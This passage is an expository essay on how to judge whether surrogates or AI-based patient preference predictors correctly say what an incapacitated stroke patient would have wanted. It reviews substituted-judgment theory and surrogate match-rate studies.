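# Validating models of a person's values when that person can never confirm the answer

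## The person who cannot be asked

Surrogate decision-making is the practice of choosing medical treatment for a patient who cannot choose for herself. In many countries the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, so a good decision depends on predicting that choice accurately. Relatives make most of these predictions today, and for almost twenty years researchers have proposed computer models that might make better ones. It is hard to tell whether these predictions are right, because only the patient could confirm them, and she often dies without regaining the ability to answer.

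Suppose a 71-year-old widow has a severe stroke and, four days later, is still unconscious and on a ventilator. The doctors think she could survive, though probably with a serious disability. They ask her only daughter whether to continue or to remove the ventilator and let her mother die. The mother never wrote down what she would want. The daughter remembers her saying once, on the drive home from visiting a friend in a nursing home, that she would hate to end up like that. She may have meant living in the home or being fed by strangers, or she may just have been having a bad afternoon.

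Families often face such decisions. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*.

### Who decides, and by what standard

Doctors call the mother's inability to make this decision incapacity. To pass the usual test of capacity, a patient must understand the information, appreciate what it means for her, reason about it and express a choice. Patients who are not in a coma can also fail. De Kort, Geurts and colleagues (2017), in *Advance directives, proxy opinions, and treatment restrictions in patients with severe stroke*, followed 60 Dutch patients. Physicians considered 49 of them incapacitated. Of those 49, 14 had reduced consciousness, 10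 had aphasia (a loss of language), 6 had another cognitive impairment, and 19 had some combination of these.

An advance directive is a document in which someone who still has capacity records what treatment she would want if she lost it. Only one of the 49 Dutch patients had written one. Even a directive may not settle which treatment to give. De Kort and colleagues cite a German study in which doctors considered fewer than half of the available directives applicable to patients with severe acute stroke. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) argued that no directive, however detailed, will give clear instructions for every clinical situation.

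Without a directive, the decision passes to a surrogate, usually a relative, who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. American doctors typically work down a list of relatives in state law to find the surrogate, as *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* explains. Dutch law puts adult children directly after the spouse, so in the Netherlands a widow's decision would fall to her daughter unless a court or the widow herself had appointed someone else.

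The daughter should follow the standard of substituted judgment, under which a surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen if able to decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, if she had capacity, from the ethical claim that the surrogate ought to act on the answer. The factual question calls for a predictor, which is whoever or whatever predicts the person's choice. The target is the fact the prediction has to get right, and philosophers disagree about which fact that is. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient's wishes falls back on her best interests, which happens often. In the 40 Dutch cases where surrogates advised without a written directive, they relied on wishes the patient had expressed earlier in 18 and on the patient's best interests in 22.

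Surrogates wrongly predict what patients would choose in roughly a third of cases, and many find the task distressing, so some researchers want to give them statistical help. A Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, is a model that predicts a patient's choice from what similar people say they want. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, give the example of a college-educated woman of 57 who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. A P3 would use a large survey to estimate what people of her age, education and other characteristics would want in that state.

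A Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is a model, usually a language model, that predicts a patient's choice from data about that individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training one on material such as emails, health records and questionnaires that the patient had filled in while competent. The paper also described how a P3 and a P4 could disagree about a brain-injured young woman. The P3 might predict that most women of her age and background would refuse continued tube feeding, while the P4 gave a high chance that she would want it. If the models disagreed in this way about the stroke patient, her daughter would have two conflicting forecasts, her own memory of a car journey, and no way to check any of them. No hospital had adopted either kind of model by October 2025,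 according to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025).

Outside the hospital, the system most similar to a P4 is a value-learning system, an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, statements or ratings and acts on the inference. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives a simple example of this inference. People chose between pairs of heart transplant policies, each described by six figures such as the life-years gained per transplant. A language model then received one person's past choices and any reasons they had given, and predicted their choice on a new pair.

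### What validation normally involves

Researchers normally validate a predictor by gathering cases whose answers they know or will learn, keeping those answers from the predictor, and counting how often it is right. In the heart-transplant work, the researchers held the new pair out of the history they showed the model, so they could compare its prediction with a known answer.

Researchers can check a prediction about the future by waiting. In *Prognostic value of early EEG abnormalities in severe stroke patients*, French researchers tested whether abnormalities in the brain-wave recordings of 153 stroke patients on ventilators, made a median of four days after the stroke, were associated with death or severe disability a year later. Relatives' feelings can be studied the same way. In *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients*, Gong, Sui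 and colleagues (2026) enrolled 336 surrogates in Hangzhou and built models to predict who would feel strong regret six months later. A daughter who made decisions for her mother can be asked then whether she regrets them. But if her mother has died, no one can ask what she wanted, even though her death would still count as a result in a study of prognosis.

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when someone repeats it or when another person makes it, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Isokuortti, Virta and colleagues (2023), in *One-Year Survival of Ischemic Stroke Patients Requiring Mechanical Ventilation*, classified why each of 121 Helsinki patients had needed a ventilator, and when they cross-checked their readings of the records, they agreed 81% of the time. That figure measures reliability, and they could have agreed every time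 while making the same mistake. Similarly, a P4 that gives the same answer about the mother a hundred times is extremely reliable, but it may be describing someone else's values.

When researchers can't observe the target, they measure a stand-in that they hope is close to it. What healthy people say about an imagined stroke can stand in for what the mother would have said about her real one. The daughter's later regret would be a much worse stand-in, because she may regret a decision her mother would have thanked her for. A high score against a stand-in doesn't show how good the stand-in is. Rid and Wendler, who planned to test a P3 on competent patients, acknowledge that a sceptic could say such a test shows only how accurately the model "predicts what is being measured".

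### Why nobody can confirm the answer

Several critics of the P4 have argued that nobody could validate its predictions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that this is a problem but argue, for four reasons, that it affects every method of predicting what an incapacitated person wanted, including the daughter's.

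First, there may be no specific record of what the patient wanted or how she thought about the issue. The mother's remark in the car didn't mention a ventilator or a stroke, and the only record of it is her daughter's memory. Remarks like this also don't always reach the doctor. One of the Dutch stroke survivors told de Kort and colleagues that he had discussed his wishes with his relatives beforehand, yet his physician had reported no such wishes.

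Second, nobody can ask her now, because she is unconscious and can't express any feelings or preferences. Earp and colleagues add that when an incapacitated patient can still express some, doctors should find out what they are, because they may be a clue to her earlier preferences or deserve weight of their own.

Third, if the doctors withhold treatment and the mother dies, or if she never regains capacity, nobody can ask her afterwards. This makes the evidence lopsided, because she may be able to correct her daughter for wrongly continuing treatment but not for wrongly stopping it. Among the 18 Dutch patients whose surrogates reported earlier wishes, 17 had restrictions placed on their treatment, such as an order not to resuscitate, and only three were alive at six months. Among the 22 whose surrogates went by best interests, 13 were alive. The numbers are small and the two groups may have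 differed in how ill they were, but the surrogates who claimed to know what the patient wanted were the ones the researchers could check least often.

The fourth reason, Earp and colleagues write, is that even when a patient recovers, nobody can be sure her answer is the one she would have given before she lost capacity. A serious illness can change what someone cares about, sometimes so deeply that Earp and colleagues doubt whether she is still the same person.

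Earp and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from incapacity itself. A hospital cannot escape it by replacing substituted judgment with best interests, or a model with a relative. Researchers can, however, find the best available approximations and compare the methods on those. The established approach is to ask competent people about carefully described imaginary illnesses and see which predictor comes closest to their answers. Researchers could also study people close to losing capacity, giving the predictor only earlier data and comparing its predictions with what those people say shortly before the loss and, where possible, after recovery.

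Critics such as Rzepinski and colleagues hold that a decision based on a P4 should be certain to match the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that no existing or proposed method comes close to such certainty, and that patients themselves could not meet the standard either.

Earp and colleagues are surely right about certainty, but a purely comparative test can only show the daughter whether a P3 does better than relatives, not how often either is right about people in her mother's state. Even the ranking may not hold for real decisions. A P3 learns from survey answers about imagined illness, so a test made up of more such answers favours it. The daughter watched how her mother coped with being widowed, and that knowledge might help little with a questionnaire but a good deal with a real decision. Earp and colleagues call the comparison fair, but it is fair only if the stand-in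 favours none of the predictors.

### Late answers, changed people and silence

Suppose the mother wakes after ten days with her memory and judgment intact, or the daughter finds a signed letter about ventilators while clearing out a desk a month later. In both cases the true answer comes late, and a researcher who had kept the daughter's prediction and a model's could score them as usual. Something similar happened with the one Dutch patient who had a written directive. He had asked for restricted care if he became dependent on others, and six months after his stroke he still agreed with what he had written.

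Now suppose the mother wakes slowly, spends months in rehabilitation, cannot walk, and says she is glad to be alive. If the daughter had thought her mother would refuse the ventilator, she may have been wrong, or she may have been right about her mother before the stroke changed her. The mother's words are consistent with both explanations. Researchers use the term response shift for a change in someone's internal standards and values that follows a change in health, and de Kort and colleagues name it as one reason directives and relatives' opinions are hard to use after a stroke. Memory adds another difficulty, since two of the three Dutch survivors whose surrogates had reported earlier wishes could not recall expressing any. The relatives may have misremembered, or the patients may have forgotten.

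Values may also change while a patient is unable to communicate. Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, discusses patients with covert awareness, who are conscious but show no outward sign of it. Such a patient may hold values that differ from her past ones, and Graham argues that surrogates should therefore go by how she is likely to experience her condition now. Anyone who wants to validate a prediction against the answer of a person whose values have changed must first decide whether her earlier or later self has the authority to give that answer, which data cannot settle.

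Most patients put on a ventilator after a stroke, though, never give an answer. *One-year survival in acute stroke patients requiring mechanical ventilation* covers 419 patients treated between 1997 and 2016, of whom only 96 (23%) were alive a year after admission. The Helsinki patients, who were treated more recently and all had ischaemic strokes, in which the blood supply to part of the brain fails, did better, but 55% of them still died within a year. Some survivors cannot answer either. Four of the Dutch survivors could not complete the interview at six months, three because of aphasia and one because he or she was dying, so at most 19 of the original 49 patients could have given any answer by then. The decision also comes early. When the Helsinki doctors withdrew life support, they did so on average 3.8 days after putting the patient on the ventilator. For patients who die, any evidence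 about a predictor's accuracy has to come from other people who can still answer, or from what the patients themselves said while they could.

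## What a correct prediction would be correct about

At least four different facts about the mother could make an answer to "What would she want?" correct, and they don't always support the same answer.

### Four candidate targets

The simplest target is the last preference the mother held while competent. Suppose that after visiting her friend in the nursing home, she decided, without telling anyone, that she would refuse a ventilator after any serious stroke, and she never changed her mind. For this target, the right answer is to remove the ventilator.

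Another candidate is the choice she would make now if she were briefly competent and informed. According to *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025), most clinical ethicists have at some point asked what a patient would say "if we could talk to them right now". Suppose the mother could wake for an hour with a clear head, and the doctors told her that she would probably walk with a frame and talk slowly. When she made her decision, she was picturing her friend, who could no longer speak or feed herself. She might well ask for two more weeks on the ventilator to see how things go.

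A prediction could also aim to identify the choice that best fits her deeper values. Phillips and Wendler (2014) proposed the endorsed life approach, in which the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed the P4, take a similar view in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), where they write that the model should infer the values and preferences a patient held when she was last autonomous, rather than surface choices. Suppose the mother has arranged her old age around not being a burden on her daughter, who would give up her job to nurse her. Removing the ventilator would then fit her values better, even though she would ask to keep it if she woke for that hour. People sometimes choose against their own values when they are frightened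 or under pressure, as Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) found in the literature they reviewed for *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

The last candidate is her present interests, meaning what would be good for her from now on, whatever she used to think. They include what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called experiential interests, such as being free of pain. If she would recover enough to enjoy her days, her present interests favour continuing.

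So if the daughter tells the doctors that her mother would refuse the ventilator, she is right about her mother's last preference and deeper values but wrong about her mother's informed choice and present interests. Even a researcher who knew everything about the mother couldn't judge whether the prediction was correct until someone had chosen which of these four it should match.

Most ethicists would consider a patient's best interests only as a last resort, but they disagree about what comes first. According to Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, some give priority to decisions the patient made in advance, while others consider an advance directive obsolete once it no longer matches what she would decide now. Another proposal is to aim for the decision she would endorse after recovering.

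The confusion is old. Broström traces substituted judgment to nineteenth-century law on people whom courts called lunatics. Relatives would ask for a share of income that such a person did not need, and a court could grant it if he would have given the money away when of sound mind. Courts differed on whether to ask what this particular man would have done or what any reasonable person in his position would have done.

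### An incomplete question

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the usual formulation of substituted judgment is too incomplete to guide a surrogate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A surrogate who applies the standard has to work out what the patient really would have decided if circumstances had been different in certain ways.
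2. The usual formulation specifies only one difference, which is that the patient is competent. It leaves open how competent she is, and what her beliefs, mood, commitments and surroundings are when she decides.
3. What she would decide can depend on these details.
4. Neither the usual formulation nor the aim of respecting her autonomy singles out one set of details as the right one.
5. So until someone supplies the details and defends them, there may be no single answer to what she would have decided.

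*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* reconstructs Broström and colleagues' argument that there is no obvious version of the patient for a surrogate to imagine. The surrogate could imagine the patient as she was when last competent, but many people lose capacity slowly, so her judgment may already have been poor by then. Imagining her when her mind was at its best might mean consulting someone thirty years younger. Imagining her in her characteristic state of mind may not help either. Broström and colleagues describe a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life and who, in that state, would probably have been too apathetic to decide at all. The surrogate could instead imagine an ideally calm and well-informed version of the patient, but that person never existed, and it's unclear how obeying her would respect the actual patient's autonomy.

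One could reply that the details often don't matter. If the mother would have refused the ventilator at 50 and at 71, in good spirits and in bad, then it is true that she would have refused, whichever details the question specifies. The argument would then apply only to patients whose answer would vary with the details. But these may be the patients for whom a prediction matters most, since families need less help when the answer is obvious.

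In a later paper in the same thesis, Broström and Johansson complete the question and defend their choice. They argue that the surrogate should imagine favourable conditions, in which the patient knows the relevant facts, has thought the matter through and isn't under undue influence from others. This complicates validation because a competent person who tells a researcher what she would want after a stroke is reporting a preference she has now about a hypothetical situation, while substituted judgment concerns the preference she would have under conditions that don't hold. A relative could therefore mispredict what she reports and still be right about that hypothetical preference.

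Broström concludes that no study comparing surrogates' predictions with people's stated answers could show that surrogates are bad at substituted judgment. That seems too strong, because the answer someone gives without careful thought is still evidence of what she would say after thinking carefully. If her daughter predicts the unconsidered answer badly, we need a positive reason to think the daughter would predict the considered one better, and Broström argues only that this is conceivable.

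*A Mixed Judgment Standard* avoids the problem by arguing that the surrogate should ask "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" The paper gives the example of Phil, a retired philosopher who cared most about rational inquiry and his family. Late in life he became so anxious that he avoided even minor decisions, and then a stroke left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. Before he became anxious, he would probably have wanted it removed, but afterward he would have found that decision too daunting. His daughter imagines caring about what he cared about, makes the decision herself, and has the respirator removed, so she doesn't have to choose between the younger and the older Phil. The paper argues that values are more stable than preferences and that other people can learn them by watching someone for long enough.

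This may be good advice for a daughter, but it makes her decisions harder to check. Two sisters could agree completely about their mother's values and still decide differently, because each weighs those values in her own way. By this standard neither would be mistaken, so comparing their decisions with the mother's own choice would no longer be the right test. The paper expects such decisions to be close to the mother's own choice in practice, but acknowledges that this would have to be tested.

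Asking what a patient would choose if she were competent also raises a logical problem. In 1983 the philosopher Edward Wierenga pointed out that a competent patient would often not be in the condition that makes the decision necessary. A competent mother would not be unconscious on a ventilator, so she would have no reason to refuse it. Deborah Barnbaum replied in 1999 that the surrogate should ask what the competent patient would agree to have done to her in her actual, incapacitated state. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that such a repair may solve the logical problem, but they think it does too little to address why a hypothetical choice should matter morally. The repair also doesn't specify the imagined mother's mood or how long she has had to think.

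### When she never considered the question

Suppose the mother never thought about ventilators. She had no last preference about them, so there is nothing for a prediction of that preference to match. There may still be a fact about her informed choice, just as there is a fact about whether a glass would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. If she had firmly believed all her life that doctors should never withdraw life support, she would have wanted to stay on the ventilator, even if she had never thought about ventilators.

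But some people only make up their minds when someone asks them, and what they decide depends on who asks and how. They may have no hidden answer to discover, and their deeper values may not supply one either. The mother may have valued both her independence and time with her family without ever having to rank them. Under the mixed judgment standard, the daughter would rank them, so the ranking would be the daughter's rather than the mother's.

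This problem became extreme when nineteenth-century courts eventually extended substituted judgment to people who had never been competent. Broström notes that there could be no meaningful evidence of what such a person would have decided, beyond what a reasonable person would do. A judge could still make a sensible decision, but there was no way for it to be correct about what that person would have chosen.

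A language model can produce a fluent answer about ventilators from the emails of someone who had no view on them, which makes it easier to miss that there was nothing to predict. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 is unnecessary if relevant evidence about the individual exists and can't help if it doesn't. The first claim is less convincing than the second, because the evidence may be scattered across thousands of messages that a patient's daughter has no time to read in the four days after a stroke. But if the patient never formed a preference, a P4 can't find one in those messages either.

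One way to make sense of validation in these cases is to treat the target as a probability. Suppose the mother could wake ten times, competent and informed each time in a different but reasonable way, and would refuse the ventilator on seven of them. A predictor that answers "refuse" is then neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, while one that gives a 70% chance of refusal exactly matches how often she would refuse.

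Researchers can't wake her repeatedly to test a model's prediction that she has a 70% chance of refusing, but they can take all the competent people who received the same prediction and check whether about 70% of them refuse. A model that passes this test at every level of probability is well calibrated. But it would also pass if seven in ten of those people would always refuse and the other three never would. Calibration therefore can't show whether one woman's answer could have gone either way or was settled but the model couldn't predict it. Asking the same people again can help distinguish these two cases.

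A more modest test is whether a predictor avoids options that the patient would have rejected no matter how she was asked. If the mother had no settled view, both continuing and stopping might pass, and the family would need another basis for deciding, such as her present interests. A predictor that reported she probably had no view would be useful, but a researcher who only counts matches would give it no credit for that.

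### The contented patient with dementia

A famous case about dementia suggests that more information would not solve the problem in the stroke case. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

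Dworkin thought the doctors should respect the document. He argued that besides experiential interests, people have critical interests, which concern whether their life as a whole is good by their own standards. Margo may have thought that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, and her present enjoyment doesn't show that she was wrong.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed and gave priority to the patient as she is now. She and John Robertson had already argued in 1989 that dementia can transform someone so radically that she should not count as the same person. If so, doctors who follow the document let one person decide for another. A weaker version of the objection doesn't depend on any theory of identity. Broström explains that even if Margo is the same person, the considerations that led her to sign may no longer be relevant to her, and it's then unclear why they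 should outweigh her current interests.

Margo's last preference was to refuse treatment, and on Dworkin's account her deeper values support the refusal. Her present interests favour the antibiotics. Her informed choice depends on how we imagine her. If we imagine her as she was when she signed the document, she will refuse the antibiotics again, but if she also remembers how pleasant her afternoons have been, she might accept them.

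Very little is left to find out in this case. The doctors have her signature and can see that she is happy. A model that predicted her refusal and a nurse who expected her to enjoy another year could both be perfectly accurate. Their predictions support different decisions because one is about what she would refuse and the other is about what she would enjoy, and no validation study can determine which should guide the doctors.

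The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they can no longer work out how to act on those values. A predictor that learned only from what such a patient wrote before her illness would miss the values she has now. But the mother in the stroke case is unconscious and shows no current view that could conflict with her old one, so Dresser's objection has less force on the fourth day of her coma than it would if she woke up changed.

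### Whether matching is enough

Some critics of predictive models think a correct prediction isn't enough to respect the patient, even when everyone agrees on what the model should predict. If the daughter tossed a coin and happened to pick what her mother would have chosen, it would be strange to say that she had respected her mother's wishes.

The critics' main complaint about the P3 is that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. Refolo and colleagues analysed 16 publications on AI-based predictors and found more arguments against them than for them. One argument against them is that a statistical prediction overlooks people's ability to form and revise their preferences for reasons. The philosopher Stephen John makes a narrower complaint, that a predictor should not use certain facts about a patient. Mainz (2022) illustrates this in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from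 higher-order preferences* with a religious man who might want a model to consider his religion but not his ethnicity.

Defenders of the P3 reply that it uses such facts as evidence of what a patient would choose, not as reasons for choosing it. Being a 71-year-old widow can help predict that the mother would refuse a ventilator even if it isn't why she would refuse. Besides, what happens to her depends on which treatment she gets, not on how her surrogate chose it. This is a good reply if the aim is to give her the treatment she would have chosen. It also suggests that the main problem with the coin is how often it would be wrong, and an accurate model wouldn't have that problem.

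This complaint largely doesn't apply to the P4, which uses evidence about the individual. But Annoni (2025) objected that even a P4 can't respect a patient's autonomy, because respect requires her actual consent. If matching her values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on the grounds that she would probably approve. Earp and colleagues answer that deceiving a competent patient undermines her current choice, which takes priority, whereas an unconscious patient has no current choice to undermine. They add that Annoni's standard would also rule out accepted practices such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients. In their view, respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and following someone's earlier values shows more of it than relying only on other people's view of her best interests.

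Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?*, question whether hypothetical choices deserve this respect. The thesis lists common reasons for respecting a competent person's decision, including that choosing freely is valuable in itself and that people are accountable for what they choose. An unconscious patient isn't choosing anything, so these two reasons don't seem to apply. Another listed reason, that people are the best judges of their own interests, arguably applies in part, because what the mother would have chosen is some evidence of what is good for her.

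Broström suggests that the moral point of substituted judgment is to respect the patient by taking her perspective seriously. On this view, a surrogate who honestly tries does no moral harm through inaccuracy alone. That is hard to accept when a patient spends months on a ventilator she would have refused. But the view helps explain what would be missing if a hospital followed an accurate model and nobody thought about the mother.

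Broström also distinguishes between using a standard to judge decisions and using it to make them. "Choose what you would want for yourself" is a poor definition of the right decision for someone else, but following it might still lead many surrogates to the right decision. A study in which relatives try to predict a patient's choice therefore tests one method of reaching that decision. If they do badly, another instruction might work better.

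Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that even if the objection to impersonal evidence succeeds, predictors could make best-interest decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and that such decisions are common in intensive care. This use would avoid the dispute about autonomy, but it would change the target from what patients would choose to what is good for them. A model that matches what patients say they would choose would still need a separate test against the new target.

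### Patients who do not want to be predicted

People also have preferences about how others decide for them. Mainz calls these second-order preferences, and calls preferences about the treatment itself first-order. In his example, Adam hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his care. He then has a severe brain haemorrhage. His mother believes he would refuse life support, and all his other relatives believe he would want it. His mother is right, though Adam never told anyone. If the doctors exclude her, as he wished, he stays on life support he would have refused. If they use a P3 and it predicts correctly, he gets the treatment decision he wanted, but perhaps by a method he would have rejected.

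Mainz sees no principled reason to put first-order preferences above second-order ones when nobody knows which the patient held more strongly. The objection applies to any method of predicting what treatment a patient would choose, whether that means using a computer model or asking her daughter.

Most people seem willing to be predicted. Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor used in decisions about them if a car accident left them incapacitated. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9% supported this and 15.2% opposed it. A hospital that used a predictor for everyone would therefore go against the wishes of roughly one patient in seven. It could try to predict who those patients are, but they might object to that prediction too, and Mainz notes that this could lead to an infinite regress.

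In practice the regress probably stops early, because few people have views about how others should predict their views on prediction. Hospitals and family doctors could also ask people for their views on prediction while they are competent. This wouldn't help a patient who was never asked, such as the mother, but the question is much easier to answer in advance than what she would want after every possible stroke.

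### How closely people want their wishes followed

In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directive Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) interviewed 150 competent dialysis patients. They asked each patient whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway a doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so were in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

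In *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013) asked 503 people aged 50 or over who lived near Ann Arbor, Michigan, a similar question about joining dementia research after losing capacity. The participants read about four imaginary studies and said whether they would want to take part in each. They then said how much leeway they would give a close family member to choose the opposite.

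| Imaginary study | Would take part | Would give some or complete leeway |
|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture for a diagnostic test | 84% | 69% |
| Trial of a new drug | 92% | 71% |
| Trial of a vaccine | 55% | 61% |
| Early trial of gene transfer by brain surgery | 48% | 57% |

People who wanted to take part gave leeway more often (74–81%, depending on the study) than people who did not (36–43%). More than a third of those who said no would still let a relative enrol them.

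The participants' willingness to give leeway doesn't seem to come from ignorance about dementia research. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 212 of them to a day of expert talks and small-group discussion, while the others received either written material or only the surveys. Compared with the survey-only group, people assigned to the discussion day became somewhat more willing to give leeway in three of the four scenarios, although for the vaccine trial the difference had faded a month later.

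The main reason people gave for allowing leeway was that their relatives might have better information when the time came. Those who refused it tended to see it as a matter of principle, and one wrote that "the choices I make about my fate are mine". The results are limited because only 29% of the eligible people the researchers contacted agreed to take part, most of those who gave leeway chose "some", which the survey did not define, and joining a study is a very different decision from removing a ventilator.

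Even so, both studies suggest that not every mismatch is an error. If the mother had said she would refuse a ventilator but had given her daughter complete leeway, the daughter could keep her on one without going against her wishes as a whole. Researchers could account for this by asking each person how much leeway she would give as well as what she would choose, and by reporting mismatches separately for people who would give none.

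That adjustment might not apply equally to all predictors. The people in Michigan gave leeway to a close family member, and the dialysis patients gave it to a doctor and a surrogate. Neither group was asked about a computer model, so the permission a patient gave her daughter to depart from her stated wishes doesn't justify a P4 in doing the same.

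## Matching studies: asking the person and the predictor about imagined illness

Most of what researchers know about surrogates' accuracy comes from matching studies. In these studies, researchers ask people who can answer for themselves what they would want in imagined illnesses, then compare their answers with a predictor's. The result is a match rate, the share of questions on which the two answers agree.

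### How a matching study works

Suppose the mother and her daughter had joined a matching study the year before the stroke. It would have gone roughly like this:

1. The researchers recruit pairs, each made up of someone who can still make decisions and a relative who might one day have to decide for her.
2. They write scenarios. Each describes a condition that would leave the person unable to decide, and a treatment she could accept or refuse.
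3. They question the mother and daughter apart, so that neither can influence the other's answers.
4. They ask the mother what she would want, and they ask the daughter to predict her mother's answer rather than to say what she thinks best.
5. They count the questions on which the two answers match.

Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, ran a study like this with 64 Swiss families. They combined eight health states with three life-threatening complications to make 24 questions. In substance, one of them was:

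> After an accident you are in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but unaware. You then develop pneumonia. Would you want antibiotics?
>
> Yes / No

If the mother had answered no and the daughter had predicted yes, that would be one mismatch. If they had matched on 16 of the 24 questions, the daughter's match rate would be 67%.

Some studies use finer scales. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) described a burdensome treatment that the patient would die without, and lowered its chance of success in steps from 90% to 10%. If it failed, the patient would end up bedbound in one scenario and unaware in the other. People accepted or refused the treatment at each step, so their answers showed how low the chance of success had to be before they refused.

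The same experiment shows why the instruction to predict matters. Batteux and colleagues asked 153 people in relationships what they would choose for themselves, what they would choose for their partner, and what they thought their partner would choose. On average, people expected their partner to choose much as they would. But when they decided for their partner, they accepted treatment at odds about five percentage points worse than they thought their partner would accept. A study that asked the daughter what she would decide for her mother might therefore measure how reluctant she is to lose her mother as well as how well she knows her. Consistent with this, *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review that found higher match rates when researchers specifically told relatives to use substituted judgment.

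### About two answers in three

In an early study, *Substituted judgment* (1991), Seckler and colleagues asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, first in their current health and then with progressive dementia. Close relatives and the patients' own doctors predicted the answers. Match rates ranged from 59% to 88%, but most patients wanted resuscitation in both scenarios, so a predictor could have scored fairly well by always answering yes. After allowing for chance agreement, Seckler and colleagues judged the predictions inadequate. The patients had expected much better, with 87% believing that their family would represent their wishes accurately and 90% that their doctor would. Yet only 16% had ever discussed resuscitation with a relative and 7% with a doctor.

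Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates matched 68% of the patients' answers, and the common claim that relatives are wrong in a third of cases comes largely from this review. Shalowitz and colleagues later noted that more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. In one study, patients imagined several months in a coma on a breathing machine after a major stroke, which is close to the mother's situation.

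Match rates vary widely around the average. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, included more recent work in a review focused on scenarios involving dementia or other cognitive impairment. The median match rate was 71%, and about half the studies fell between 64% and 75%. One of the larger studies in their review, by Sulmasy and colleagues (1998), found an average of 66% across 300 pairs, with rates ranging from 37% to 73% depending on the scenario.

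Across the studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, and both extremes come from one small study. In 2009 Volandes and colleagues showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave others only a verbal description. Every surrogate who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with 33% of the rest. But the video group had only eight pairs and the other group six, and the choice was between just three kinds of care.

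Another 33% comes from a study in which Whitlatch and colleagues asked 267 surrogates how important each of 24 values was to the patient. As a group, the surrogates underestimated the importance of 16 values, and the 33% appears to be the remaining eight. If so, it is the share of values the group didn't underestimate rather than the share of answers that matched, and it isn't comparable with the other figures.

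The 39% match rate that Dening and colleagues found in 60 pairs is harder to dismiss. Their surrogates matched 51% of answers about the patient's current health but only 36% of answers about a severe stroke with coma. In 235 pairs, Bravo and colleagues also found a match rate of 36% for stroke, compared with 71% for severe dementia. Scales with more than two possible answers would make matching harder and could explain part of these low rates. Even so, a daughter making decisions after a parent's stroke can't assume that the usual two-thirds match rate applies to her.

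### Which answers are hard to predict

Frey and colleagues sorted their 24 questions by how much the people playing the patient agreed with one another. Nearly all of them wanted treatment if their kidneys failed. Most would refuse it if a brain tumour had left them needing heavy nursing, and they split about evenly in one of the coma scenarios. On the eight questions where a clear majority wanted treatment, predictions matched the patient's answer about 85% of the time. The figure was 70% where a clear majority refused, and 60% where there was no clear majority.

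Relatives predict best on the questions where they need to know least about the patient. If almost everybody would accept dialysis, a daughter can predict her mother's answer without knowing anything particular about her. Researchers can therefore raise or lower a match rate by changing the mix of questions, which makes rates from studies with different scenarios hard to compare.

The same pattern appears in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), which asked 200 pairs about four decisions on the first treatment of a stroke. One was whether to have a clot-dissolving drug, and the other three offered an alternative to it.

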